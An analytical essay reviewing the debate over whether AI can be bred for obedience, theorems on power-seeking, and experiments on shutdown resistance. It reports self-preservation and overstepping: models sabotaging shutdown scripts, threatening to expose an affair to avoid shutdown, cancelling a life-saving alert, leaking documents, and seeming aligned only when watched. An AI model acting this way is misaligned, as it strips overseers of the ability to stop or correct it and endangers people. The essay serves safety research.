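The PNAS article objects that Boudry and Friederich assume central control over copying. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights. Even if the developer selected for docility, platforms might later select versions that hold users' attention, and criminals might select versions that are good at attacks. The article calls this process closer to ecology than to animal breeding.

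Boudry answers that people still guide selection when many of them breed separately. Dog breeds and the crops of medieval Europe came from the separate and often unconscious choices of thousands of people, without a central programme. He thinks that all AI should be less likely to develop into one selfish type because different people want different things. An AI bred to be addictive would be harmful because of what its makers wanted, as cigarettes are.

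This answers the claim that having many selectors amounts to natural selection, and the reply in PNAS does not return to the point. The practical objection still holds, because variety protects against a bad average but does little to prevent the worst case. If 1,000 groups modify open models, and each independently has a 0.1% chance per year of releasing an agent that copies itself without supervision, the probability that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. One release can happen even if the other 999 groups have all bred docile systems. Developers also cannot recall a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded, whereas a medieval farmer could stop sowing a bad strain of wheat.

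#### Wool, sugar and intelligence

The PNAS article also warns that selecting AI for cognitive ability, unlike selecting sheep for wool or beet for sugar, could erode human control by narrowing the cognitive gap that lets people stay in control.

Boudry replies that developers have selected chess programs for strength over several decades, and that the programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. He says a desire to dominate does not come with cognitive ability. Designers would have to program it in, or it would have to arise through thousands of generations of blind selection.

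Chess programs show that a machine can greatly exceed people at a demanding mental task without acquiring a wish to escape. But a chess program becomes better only at chess, so its progress is weak evidence about abilities that would also help a system evade its operators. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that a chess program has no conception of what it is, how people trained it or how it affects the world, and that developers will have strong incentives to build systems that do understand these things because such systems will be more powerful.

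The reply in PNAS doesn't mention chess either, but it refers to a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. Boudry has a good case that intelligence doesn't create the motive to escape, but he has not shown that people could still control a more intelligent system that acquired the motive in some other way, for example through a badly chosen objective.

#### Testing outward behaviour

Boudry concedes that people will probably have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, as Müller and colleagues warn, and that this is "not without risk". He adds that all breeders were in this position until recently, since they chose dogs by temperament and knew nothing about the genes responsible.

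The precedent is less comforting for AI because a flaw in a model is present in every copy, whereas a dog with a rare flaw may harm only one family. The model in the earlier example, which fails catastrophically in one task out of a million, would do so about ten times a day if it carried out ten million tasks a day. The poisonous potatoes in Boudry and Friederich's paper are a smaller-scale example of the same problem, since breeders who could examine only the outside of a potato sometimes produced one that was dangerous to eat.

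AI systems may also behave well only when people are watching. Lo and Zhao's formal model of human control allows for an AI system that only appears aligned to the people or programs evaluating it. A dog can learn not to steal food while its owner is in the room, but it cannot work out which of its actions will decide whether it gets to breed. Boudry shows in reply that people have long lived with this problem but offers no way to detect rare or hidden failures, so the objection remains.

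#### Apparent deception

The PNAS article treats the deceptive behaviour of current language models as evidence that breeders cannot always tell which systems are safe. Boudry thinks it is too early to speak of deception. A language model continues texts plausibly, and it has learned from text by people who sometimes lie. In a story about a rogue AI it will write like a rogue AI, just as it will declare its love in a romance. He takes this point from Séb Krier, who works at Google.

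He also appeals to the biological meaning of deception, in which a deceiver sends false signals that help it survive or reproduce. A moth with misleading patterns on its wings does not know it is deceiving anyone, but the genes for those patterns spread because the patterns fool birds. Boudry sees no such feedback in a deployed language model, because its future copies do not depend on how well it deceives. If anything, he expects deception to reduce the number of copies, since companies retrain models that people catch deceiving.

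The feedback may be stronger than he acknowledges. Developers release models that do well in evaluations and often train later versions on what users liked, so a model that deceives people without being caught could leave more descendants than an honest one. How often this happens is an empirical question. Retraining removes only the deception that developers detect.

Müller and colleagues reply, without addressing motive, that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. The system could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with variation. For example, a model that obtains a password while only playing a part can still use it. Boudry partly accepts this when he says that the appearance of deception "can be worrying enough". His distinction between imitated and evolved deception matters much less for the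 consequences of deception than for predicting when it will occur, because a habit copied from fiction should depend more on context than an evolved strategy would.

#### The precautionary principle

The July reply opens with the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues conclude that, since some experts consider the collapse of society possible, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

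Boudry objects that this kind of precaution ignores the harm done by holding a technology back. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which left people breathing smoke from fossil fuels, and for the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots that COVID-19 caused far more often. But he accepts that a narrower rule, like the one the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed, might apply to risks that are both catastrophic and irreversible.

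Boudry makes the stronger case on the precautionary principle. The Rio passage calls for cost-effective measures, so it still requires some weighing of costs, and it doesn't say that the worst expert forecast should decide policy. His other complaint, that the debate needs more people who understand goals and interests in living things, is less convincing against this team because two of its three members are biologists.

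The April article also compared AI with the pandemic, asking whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry replied that the coronavirus's lineage had undergone hundreds of millions of years of selection in wild animals, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues said he had misread them, and that they meant people knew before COVID-19 how new animal diseases could arise, and stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped every route in advance, and says that many epidemiologists had expected influenza to cause the next pandemic. If he is right about this, it seems a reason to want general safeguards against self-copying AI, because regulators could not rely on predicting the exact form it would take.

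### If some systems go feral

Both sides accept that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich had already written that AI systems competing for survival over many generations could be expected to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They could not rule out someone setting up such a contest deliberately, or systems escaping by accident. In 2026 Boudry went further and called it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral. He agrees with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that any incomplete attempt to eradicate such AI would favour the strains hardest to remove, and he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

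He disagrees about how bad this would be. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely eat all their prey. He thinks only a system that improved itself too fast for anyone to respond could win permanently.

These precedents are weaker than they seem. Boudry and Friederich themselves list most computer viruses as marginal cases of evolution because they do not mutate, so antivirus software has mostly been tested against programs that could not evolve. Some viruses alter their own code, as Boudry notes, but their programmers wrote them to do so. A parasite that kills off its hosts also dies out, which limits how deadly it can become. Feral AI would face a similar limit only while it needed people to run power stations and replace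 broken machines.

Boudry mentions one exception, the large animals that human hunters drove to extinction at the end of the last ice age. He thinks it doesn't apply because those animals were far less intelligent than people, whereas feral AI would face domesticated AI working for people. For this defence to work, people would need to breed systems capable enough to track down the feral ones and still obedient enough to be trusted.

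## What the theorems on power-seeking show

People who expect capable AI to resist control and people who expect to breed it for obedience disagree first about whether optimisation alone leads to self-preservation. Russell's coffee robot stops people from switching it off because of one particular goal, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom claimed that almost any final goal would have this effect. Several researchers have since tried to prove a version of that claim, which requires precise definitions of "goal", "power" and "almost any".

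Most of their theorems are about Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that learns from rewards. The model has states that the world can be in and actions that take the agent from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance. Each state has a reward, a number that measures how good the state is for the agent, so a goal is a list of rewards. A discount rate, γ, determines how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the highest possible discounted total of rewards.

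### Four end states

Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on. If it stays on, it can move to any of three end states, A, B or C, and remain there for good. Shutdown is a fourth end state. The agent optimises only its long-run average reward, so rewards collected on the way to an end state don't matter.

If the four rewards are independent random draws from one continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest, so shutdown is best in one case in four. With 99 other end states instead of three, shutdown would be best in one case in a hundred. The agent usually stays on because most of the states that could have the highest reward are out of reach once it is off.

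The same proportion holds without random draws. Four different rewards, say 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them.

### Power and symmetry

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, extended this kind of counting to environments of any finite size. They define the power of a state as the ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

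POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the discounted total reward that an optimal policy collects from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward of s itself, and E means the average over a range of possible goals. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent can't influence which state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, so it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

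Suppose the rewards are uniform draws between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets 0.5 per step on average, so its power is 0.5. An agent that can still choose between A, B and C takes the best of the three, which averages 0.75. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. In this model, a state promotes a goal if an optimal agent can collect more reward from there.

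The main theorems compare the futures that two actions make available. One set of futures contains a copy of another if swapping some states in pairs turns every future in the second set into a future in the first. In the example, swapping shutdown with A turns "shut down for good" into "stay in A for good", so the futures after staying on contain a copy of the single future after shutting down.

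The proof relies on this symmetry. If an assignment of rewards favours shutdown, such as 10 for shutdown, 6 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, swapping the rewards of shutdown and A gives a different assignment that favours staying on. Every assignment that favours shutdown can be paired with another in this way, so they can never outnumber those that favour staying on. Of the 24 ways to assign these four rewards, 18 favour staying on and 6 favour shutdown, because staying on allows B and C as well as A.

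Turner and colleagues prove that this holds at any discount rate, provided the agent cannot reach either set of futures in some other way. For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, they need to compare only the states or cycles in which it could end up. Such an agent tends not to end up in any one state. A robot probably won't stay for ever in the exact centre of a room, though it may pass through. But an agent cannot leave shutdown once it has entered it, so most goals favour avoiding it. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of long-run patterns. Most reward functions, whether or not they relate to the game's score, therefore make it best to avoid the ghosts.

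"Most" is weaker here than in ordinary speech, because it means only that at least as many assignments favour one side as the other. The symmetry condition is also strict, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events can make it hard to meet. Suppose staying on led to A, B or C at random, and the agent could not influence which. The agent would have three possible futures but no choice between them, and with uniform draws shutdown would be better half the time.

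Optimal agents do not always choose the option with more power, so the result is not true by definition, even though power is the ability to get reward and optimal agents get as much reward as they can. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Alexander Turner, the paper's lead author, conceded that one relationship he had shown in an early version was "a bit tautological" and softened his wording. The later paper includes a counterexample in which an agent can take a detour to a position with three possible end states, or go directly to a position with only two of them. The detour leads to more power, 0.75 against about 0.67. But the best of the three states is usually one of those two, so the direct route is optimal in two cases out of three.

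### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and colleagues proved their results for optimal policies, and they caution that learned policies are rarely optimal. They also note that assuming optimality can lead to odd conclusions about power. One of the policies available to a lottery player picks the winning ticket, but nobody would say that the player has the power to win. Similarly, if only two of an agent's astronomically many possible actions lead to the best end states, its formal power includes those states, although it will probably never find them.

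Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, removed the requirement that agents act optimally. They call a decision-making procedure retargetable if changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect it towards other outcomes. Suppose the agent in the four-state example compares only two of the end states, picked at random, and goes to the better one. Shutdown is among the two half the time and is the better one in half of those cases, so the agent still shuts down in one case in four. An agent that sought out the worst state would also shut down in one case in four. The result applies to these agents because their choices change with the rewards. An agent that shut down whatever its rewards were would not be retargetable, so the result would not apply to it.

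This makes the theorem much more general. The theorem also depends little on intelligence, since a careless or perverse agent avoids shutdown as often as an optimal one. Its relevance to trained systems depends largely on whether changing the rewards in training would change what the finished system pursues. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), therefore applies the prediction only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". A model that scores well may have learned some other aim, as in Mallen and Shlegeris's account of training.

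In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) points out that Turner and Tadepalli themselves call this step "speculation", and objects that it needs a separate argument. He also thinks the theorems describe an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but with the mind of a simple reinforcement learner. He notes that psychologists use reinforcement learning models for much of animal behaviour but consider them badly incomplete for people. An agent that can think about the reasons for and against shutting down may not treat shutdown as one state among many. Retargetability weakens this objection somewhat, because it covers any decision that depends on the expected utility of outcomes, however sophisticated the reasoning, but it doesn't cover an agent that refuses certain actions regardless of their outcomes.

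Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, added training to the formal model. They consider the set of goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume the agent has learned one of them. The agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or avoid shutdown. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

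In the four-state example, suppose training has settled the agent's rewards for every state it has visited, but it has never visited A, B, C or shutdown. Many goals fit its training equally well and differ only in how they rank these four states. If every ranking is equally likely, shutdown is again best in one case in four. This is closer to what a real developer faces, since a developer can correct only the behaviour that training brings out. But a developer might have rewarded the agent for shutting down in 10,000 other rooms. Those rewards are logically consistent with any value for shutdown in a new room, but it would be strange to treat every value as equally likely.

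### Whether goals are random

Six of the 24 assignments in the example favour shutdown. If training produces one of those six 99% of the time, the agent will nearly always shut down, even though most assignments favour staying on. Counting the goals that favour each option is therefore a poor way to predict what a trained agent will do, unless something makes the goals roughly equally likely.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They state in a footnote that some assignments may be more likely than others. In their discussion, they add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to specify one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. This engineering claim is plausible, but their mathematics does not support it.

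Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, presses the objection further. He asks what the permuted goals have to do with the agent, since an agent acts on the values it has and not on rearrangements of them. They might matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, but Thorstad argues that counting them doesn't show this. He can help an old lady across the street, or he can rob, blackmail or murder her, so most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime. It doesn't follow that he could easily have become a criminal, and adding more possible crimes to the list would not make him more likely to commit one.

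Thorstad is right that counting rearrangements doesn't give a probability. His comparison with people is a less convincing reason for optimism, because it assumes that training shapes an AI system's values about as reliably as upbringing shapes a person's. He supports this assumption by pointing to the moral understanding of language models, and reports that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. The refusal shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, but it is much weaker evidence about what would guide a more capable system acting on its own.

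In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney defends using random goals for a more limited purpose, to represent ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to think it more likely to value one outcome than another. They also have no reason to think it more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. Tarsney accepts that developers may know much more than this. His argument doesn't rule out that future systems could predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power.

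### What counts as a state

The theorems also depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which an agent does harmless things like counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland has 100 states and the world outside still has only A, B and C, the best of the 103 states is in Dreamland about 97% of the time. The reasoning used to conclude that agents tend to avoid shutdown would then imply that they tend to enter Dreamland.

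| Shut down or enter Dreamland | Stay in the world | Share of random goals that favour leaving the world |
|---|---|---|
| One shutdown state | Three states with independent rewards | 25% |
| 100 Dreamland states with independent rewards | Three states with independent rewards | 97% |
| 100 Dreamland states that share one reward | Three states with independent rewards | 25% |
| One shutdown state | Three states that share one reward | 50% |

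Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If most agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy remedy for the danger. If a sophisticated agent would recognise that the Dreamland states are very similar and value them alike, we can't predict its choice from the number of states and have to ask what it cares about. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with this second answer, and it must be right for something like the coffee robot, because counting sheep does not deliver coffee.

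This answer is also more damaging to the theorems, which were supposed to hold whatever the agent cares about. Their defenders can reply that people mostly give AI systems goals about the outside world, where a system can make far more difference while it is on. That is a good reply, but it is a claim about the goals people choose. The argument then returns to Omohundro's chess robot and Russell's coffee robot, and counting states adds little to it.

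### Power without counting states

Tarsney's own theorems avoid part of this problem. He models an agent that faces a series of choices and chance events ending in one of a finite number of outcomes. At each point, the agent can choose from a set of lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. In his simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more.

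An agent with a random goal is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. That position is never worse for the agent, and can be better, because it offers everything the other does. If it extends the available lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly does, an agent with practically any goal would prefer it. Tarsney also has versions that allow states to swap places, as Turner's do, but the simple definition doesn't need this. The simple definition does not rank Dreamland above the outside world, however many states Dreamland has, because Dreamland doesn't offer the outside world's lotteries.

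Survival comes close to fitting this definition. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery available. If it could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power. But being switched off and standing idle rarely have the same consequences. An owner who switches off a coffee robot may install a faster one, and an owner who tries and fails to switch it off may lose an hour. Tarsney accepts that real choices involve trade-offs like this and will rarely, if ever, fit his simplest definitions exactly.

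He also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what an agent with a random goal will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

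| Agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants the best chance of the one good outcome. We therefore can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing which kind of goal it has.

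The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser can do better than having it, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence will predict behaviour better if some AI system has a real chance of such power than if many systems and people limit one another's power. In a world like today's, seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might value, such as a quiet life. The prediction therefore depends on how power is distributed, which the theorem takes as given.

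### From keeping options open to controlling people

None of the results so far includes people whom the agent could disempower. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when γ is close to 1. They say they do not yet formally understand when, or whether, seeking power in their sense takes power from others.

An earlier model does deal with resources that people use. In 2015 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares divided a universe into regions between which an agent can move resources. Thorstad describes their simplest case, in which each region consists of bits. The agent gains a unit of energy by irreversibly scrambling a 1, and uses a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It tries to maximise the number of 1s, with some regions weighted more than others. If each 1 has a weight of 1 in the human region and 3 elsewhere, scrambling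 a 1 in the human region to create one elsewhere gains 3 − 1 = 2, so the agent strips the human region of its 1s.

Thorstad answers that designers could give the human region a high weight. If its bits counted for 5, resources would flow towards people. This is a fair reply to the case of an agent indifferent to people. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that even with a high weight, the agent would fill the human region with as many 1s as it could and scramble the rest, whatever the inhabitants wanted. An agent that gives a high weight to the wrong measure of human welfare could interfere with people more than an indifferent one would, as in Soares's example of a system that drugs people to satisfy them.

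In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow focuses on the step from random desires to catastrophe. He accepts for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and finds that a rational agent would then tend to leave less to chance and to preserve its own desires. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require preserving one's goals.) According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but doubts that disempowering humanity would satisfy it. An agent that disempowered humanity would lose the options that come from having other agents to deal with. Keeping an option open is also different from making it as certain as possible that the option stays open, and the latter might require removing everyone who could interfere.

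Tarsney uses a pizza order to show that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. Everyone at the table wants mushrooms and green peppers, but each would give way if anyone suggested something else, so each has absolute power over the order. When people want different things and refuse to give way, power depends at least partly on who can block whom. A shutdown dispute is like this, because the system would have to remove the owner's power to stop it.

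Thorstad mainly objects that the theorems support the wrong conclusion. He argues that to derive a catastrophe from Carlsmith's premises, one must show that a wide range of agents would pursue some goal far enough to disempower humanity permanently, a claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he notes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power but do not always destroy their rivals, perhaps because they care a little about the people living in those rival states.

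This objection is strong against treating the theorems as proof that AI will destroy or subjugate humanity, but weaker against the more modest claim that people could lose control of a system. An agent that reliably prevents its owners from stopping it has already escaped their control, even if its only goal is to fetch the coffee. Thorstad regards resistance to shutdown as a later step that matters only once an agent is pursuing something catastrophic. But an owner who discovers an ordinary mistake in a system's goal already needs to be able to turn it off.

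### What a theorem about trained systems would have to show

To show whether trained systems are likely to resist shutdown, a theorem would have to start from a training procedure instead of a list of all possible goals. It would have to give the probability that this procedure, with its particular data and rewards, produces a system whose goal favours resisting shutdown in a situation that training did not cover. Krakovna and Kramar's set of goals compatible with training is a start, but the theorem would also have to establish how likely training is to produce each goal in the set, and why.

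Describing the same world in more or less detail should not change the result. One solution could be to count only the differences between states that the system represents and that matter to its goals, which would require a way to measure them. The theorem would also have to apply to systems that pursue their goals inconsistently or refuse certain actions whatever the benefit.

An estimate of how often agents would resist shutdown would also need to include what they lose by resisting. An agent that gets a reward of 10 per step in its best end state and 9.9 when shut down counts as favouring staying on, but it would give up at most 0.1 per step to do so. In the four-state example with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, staying on is better for 75% of goals if resisting loses no reward. The share falls to 55% if resisting lowers the average reward by 0.2, and to 27% if the loss is 0.5.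 Tarsney thinks the most interesting calculation still to be done is how often an agent would seek power when it is unlikely to succeed and would lose a lot by failing. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

Those who think people can breed AI for obedience would need a theorem of the same form with the opposite result, showing that systems trained with penalties for resistance also accept shutdown in untested situations where resisting would be easy and effective. Both theorems would need figures for how often training leads to each kind of goal, which researchers can get only by training systems and observing what they do in unfamiliar situations.

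## Whether present AI systems act to preserve themselves, and why

Since 2025, researchers have put language models into situations where they can evade a shutdown. Many models have done so, some in nearly every run, but in several tests a sentence or two of clearer instructions cut the rate to almost zero. The dispute is mostly about why models do it. A model that resists shutdown to finish its task should behave differently in a new situation from one that resists to keep running.

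The model may resist shutdown simply to finish its task. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and a shutdown interrupts them. Survival would then be only a means to an end, as it is for the coffee robot.

A model that acts to preserve itself in a test may instead be continuing a familiar story. People have written many stories about machines that fight to survive, and if the test resembles one of them, the model may respond as the machine in the story would.

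Training may also have given the model a stable tendency to persist, which would show up across many tasks and settings. This tendency could be a final goal or just a habit that happened to earn high scores.

| Change to the test | Finishing the task | Continuing a story | Stable tendency to persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions put shutdown above the task | Resistance disappears | It falls if the scene becomes less dramatic | Some of it remains |
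| The task is complete, or there never was one | It disappears | It depends on how the scene reads | It remains |
| The shutdown becomes permanent | No change if the task is lost either way | It rises with dramatic wording | It rises even with dry wording |
| The model suspects a test | It rises if the model takes evading the shutdown for the real task | It rises or falls with the role the test suggests | It falls if the model hides the tendency |

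### Palisade's shutdown tests

Palisade Research, an independent AI safety organisation, gave models simple maths problems and had them run a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the models received a message warning that running the command again would trigger a shutdown. They could access the shutdown script and interfere with it. In the first version of the test, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, according to News Ghana.

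Palisade then tested thirteen models. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls this the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. Palisade's Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further problems after the warning. By that measure, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the message added that it should comply even at the expense of its current task. Its rate fell to 2% only with an instruction that shutdown had priority over literally everything else.

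Moving the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt made most of the models more likely to resist, according to ScienceAlert. Developers use the system prompt for standing instructions, which should carry more authority than a user's message. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's rate of resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. These figures probably come from the system-prompt version, because Thorstad gives falling rates for the user's message. None of the three explanations clearly predicts the effect. Perhaps the models gave more weight to the request to solve the problems because it now stood alone in the user's message.

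Models resisted shutdown more often when Palisade told them "you will never run again". This counts against explaining the resistance purely as an effort to finish the task, because the maths problems go unsolved whether or not the model ever runs again. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports that Palisade suspected the dramatic wording led models to infer that they were in a fictional situation. But some models still resisted when the message made clear that only their computer environment would be turned off. That would stop the task without ending the model's existence, so the remaining resistance looks more like an effort to finish the task than self-preservation. Palisade guesses that training teaches models to put completing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully.

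Three of the thirteen models, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3, always allowed the shutdown unless Palisade explicitly told them to avoid it. Resistance can change a great deal between versions from the same company, as it did between Grok 3 and Grok 4. If all capable models are under some pressure to preserve themselves, that pressure must be weak enough for ordinary differences in training to cancel it.

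Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from Palisade's results. The test involved one kind of task and no serious harm, and the stubborn resistance came largely from one model, Grok 4. He is right about the stubborn resistance, but without an instruction to comply, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4, and an operator might well forget to include one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, drew the opposite lesson from the same experiments. He told The Guardian, in remarks that TRT World repeats, that survival is "an important instrumental step for many different goals".

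### Clearer instructions

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies how models arrive at their outputs, rebuilt Palisade's test and varied the instructions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each condition:

| What the user's message told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
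| Nothing about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |

Google DeepMind counted anything except an immediate request for the next task as a failure to comply, including looking at the shutdown script or trying to hand in the answers early, so the 7% compliance rate does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs. In the runs where Gemini had received a warning and still failed to comply, its written reasoning always mentioned the need to complete the task or save its work.

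The team also removed the conflict by asking the model to shut down only after it had submitted its answers. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, as did o3 and o4-mini in all 500 runs each. The clearer instructions also worked on the two OpenAI models. A stable tendency to persist should have produced at least some resistance once the task was done, or when the model learned that it would be wiped. However, 1,000 runs without resistance are still compatible with a true resistance rate of up to about 0.3%.

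Many of the failures seem to come from the test itself. A second copy of Gemini classified the reasoning, and people checked a sample. In 33% of the failures without a warning, the reasoning included a suspicion that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge and that the point might be to get round it. With the warning, the share was 89%. If these percentages hold for all the runs, the warning cut the number of failures without this suspicion in the reasoning from about 620 to about 18.

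Google DeepMind concludes that the experiment is better evidence of accidents caused by unclear instructions than of models with an agenda of their own. It doesn't rule out a mild preference for survival, which this test is too noisy to measure. Palisade's clarifications worked less well than Google DeepMind's even in Google DeepMind's version of the test, so a sensible operator may not find the right wording. BlueDot Impact published a one-week replication that left open whether resistance would return if the stakes were higher or the shutdown looked like a system fault.

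A critic in the discussion of the post objected that accepting this explanation means conceding the main point, because a model that blocks a shutdown to avoid interrupting its task is behaving exactly as instrumental convergence predicts. A stronger instruction, the critic argued, only overrides that behaviour in one case, and developers could not write one for every harmful shortcut. Another contributor distinguished a narrow version of the idea, in which a model protects one assigned task, from a general one, in which training has made it protect itself whatever it is doing. He thought the narrow version was enough to explain the results.

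The experiments support Omohundro's argument that AI systems will tend to protect themselves as a means to their goals, but they give almost no support to the idea that survival has become an end in itself. How dangerous self-preservation as a means is depends on the task, since an agent that manages a company's servers, unlike one that takes a maths quiz, always has work left to do and therefore a reason to keep running.

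### Blackmail and the role-play objection

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known experiment in which models went beyond tampering with a script. Models were given access to a fictional company's emails, which in one scenario reveal that a supervisor plans to shut the system down at five o'clock and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. It did so in about 84% of runs in an early version of the test, according to News Ghana, and Lawfare reports a rate of 96% for one model in the later study. In an even more contrived scenario, the model controlled the company's emergency alerts and could cancel one that would have saved the supervisor's life. Lawfare reports that the model with the 96% blackmail rate cancelled the alert in 65% of simulations.

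The later study covered 16 models from developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, according to heise online's *Study*. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, reports that in a scenario about leaking confidential documents, Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked them in 4% of runs and GPT-4o in 6%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models did so in 99% or 100%. It concludes that a goal in conflict with the user's is enough to produce such behaviour. That was true of some models in this scenario, but others rarely leaked the documents under the same pressure.

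Claude Opus 4's behaviour is especially hard to reconcile with a stable tendency to persist. It always allowed the shutdown in Palisade's test, but usually resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's. A model with a settled drive to survive should also have interfered with the shutdown script, which was easier than blackmailing a supervisor. Something in the blackmail scenario must have made the difference, and the obvious candidate is its plot. An affair, a deadline and a compromising email would set up blackmail in a thriller, and the emails gave the model little else to work with.

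This is the role-play objection, which Boudry raised in the exchange over evolvable AI. heise online's *AI models do not want to be switched off* makes a similar case with examples from the psychologist Gary Marcus. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* provides more direct evidence. The experiment put two agents in a simulated world where they were running out of the energy they needed to survive. GPT-4o attacked the other agent to take its energy in 83.3% of runs, but in only 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually shared its energy, and GPT-4.1 did neither. The percentages and the reported spread are consistent with only six runs per condition, but a fall from five attacks to one is hard to explain if GPT-4o valued survival for its own sake and took the threat seriously.

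*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) found that longer prompts increased self-preserving language in 10 of 12 models, and attributed this to the pleading and fear in human writing about survival. This evidence is weaker because a model that did have a tendency to persist would also have had more room to express it in a longer exchange, and because the experiment measured what models wrote rather than what they did.

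The role-play objection does not easily explain two of Anthropic's findings. Some models turned to blackmail when they faced replacement without any conflict over goals, so the aim of finishing a task cannot explain every case. Explicit instructions not to cause harm also failed to stop the behaviour completely. A model playing a villain might ignore such instructions because villains do, but that reasoning could explain almost any result. To be testable, the role-play explanation has to predict that the same facts will produce less blackmail when the emails read like ordinary office correspondence.

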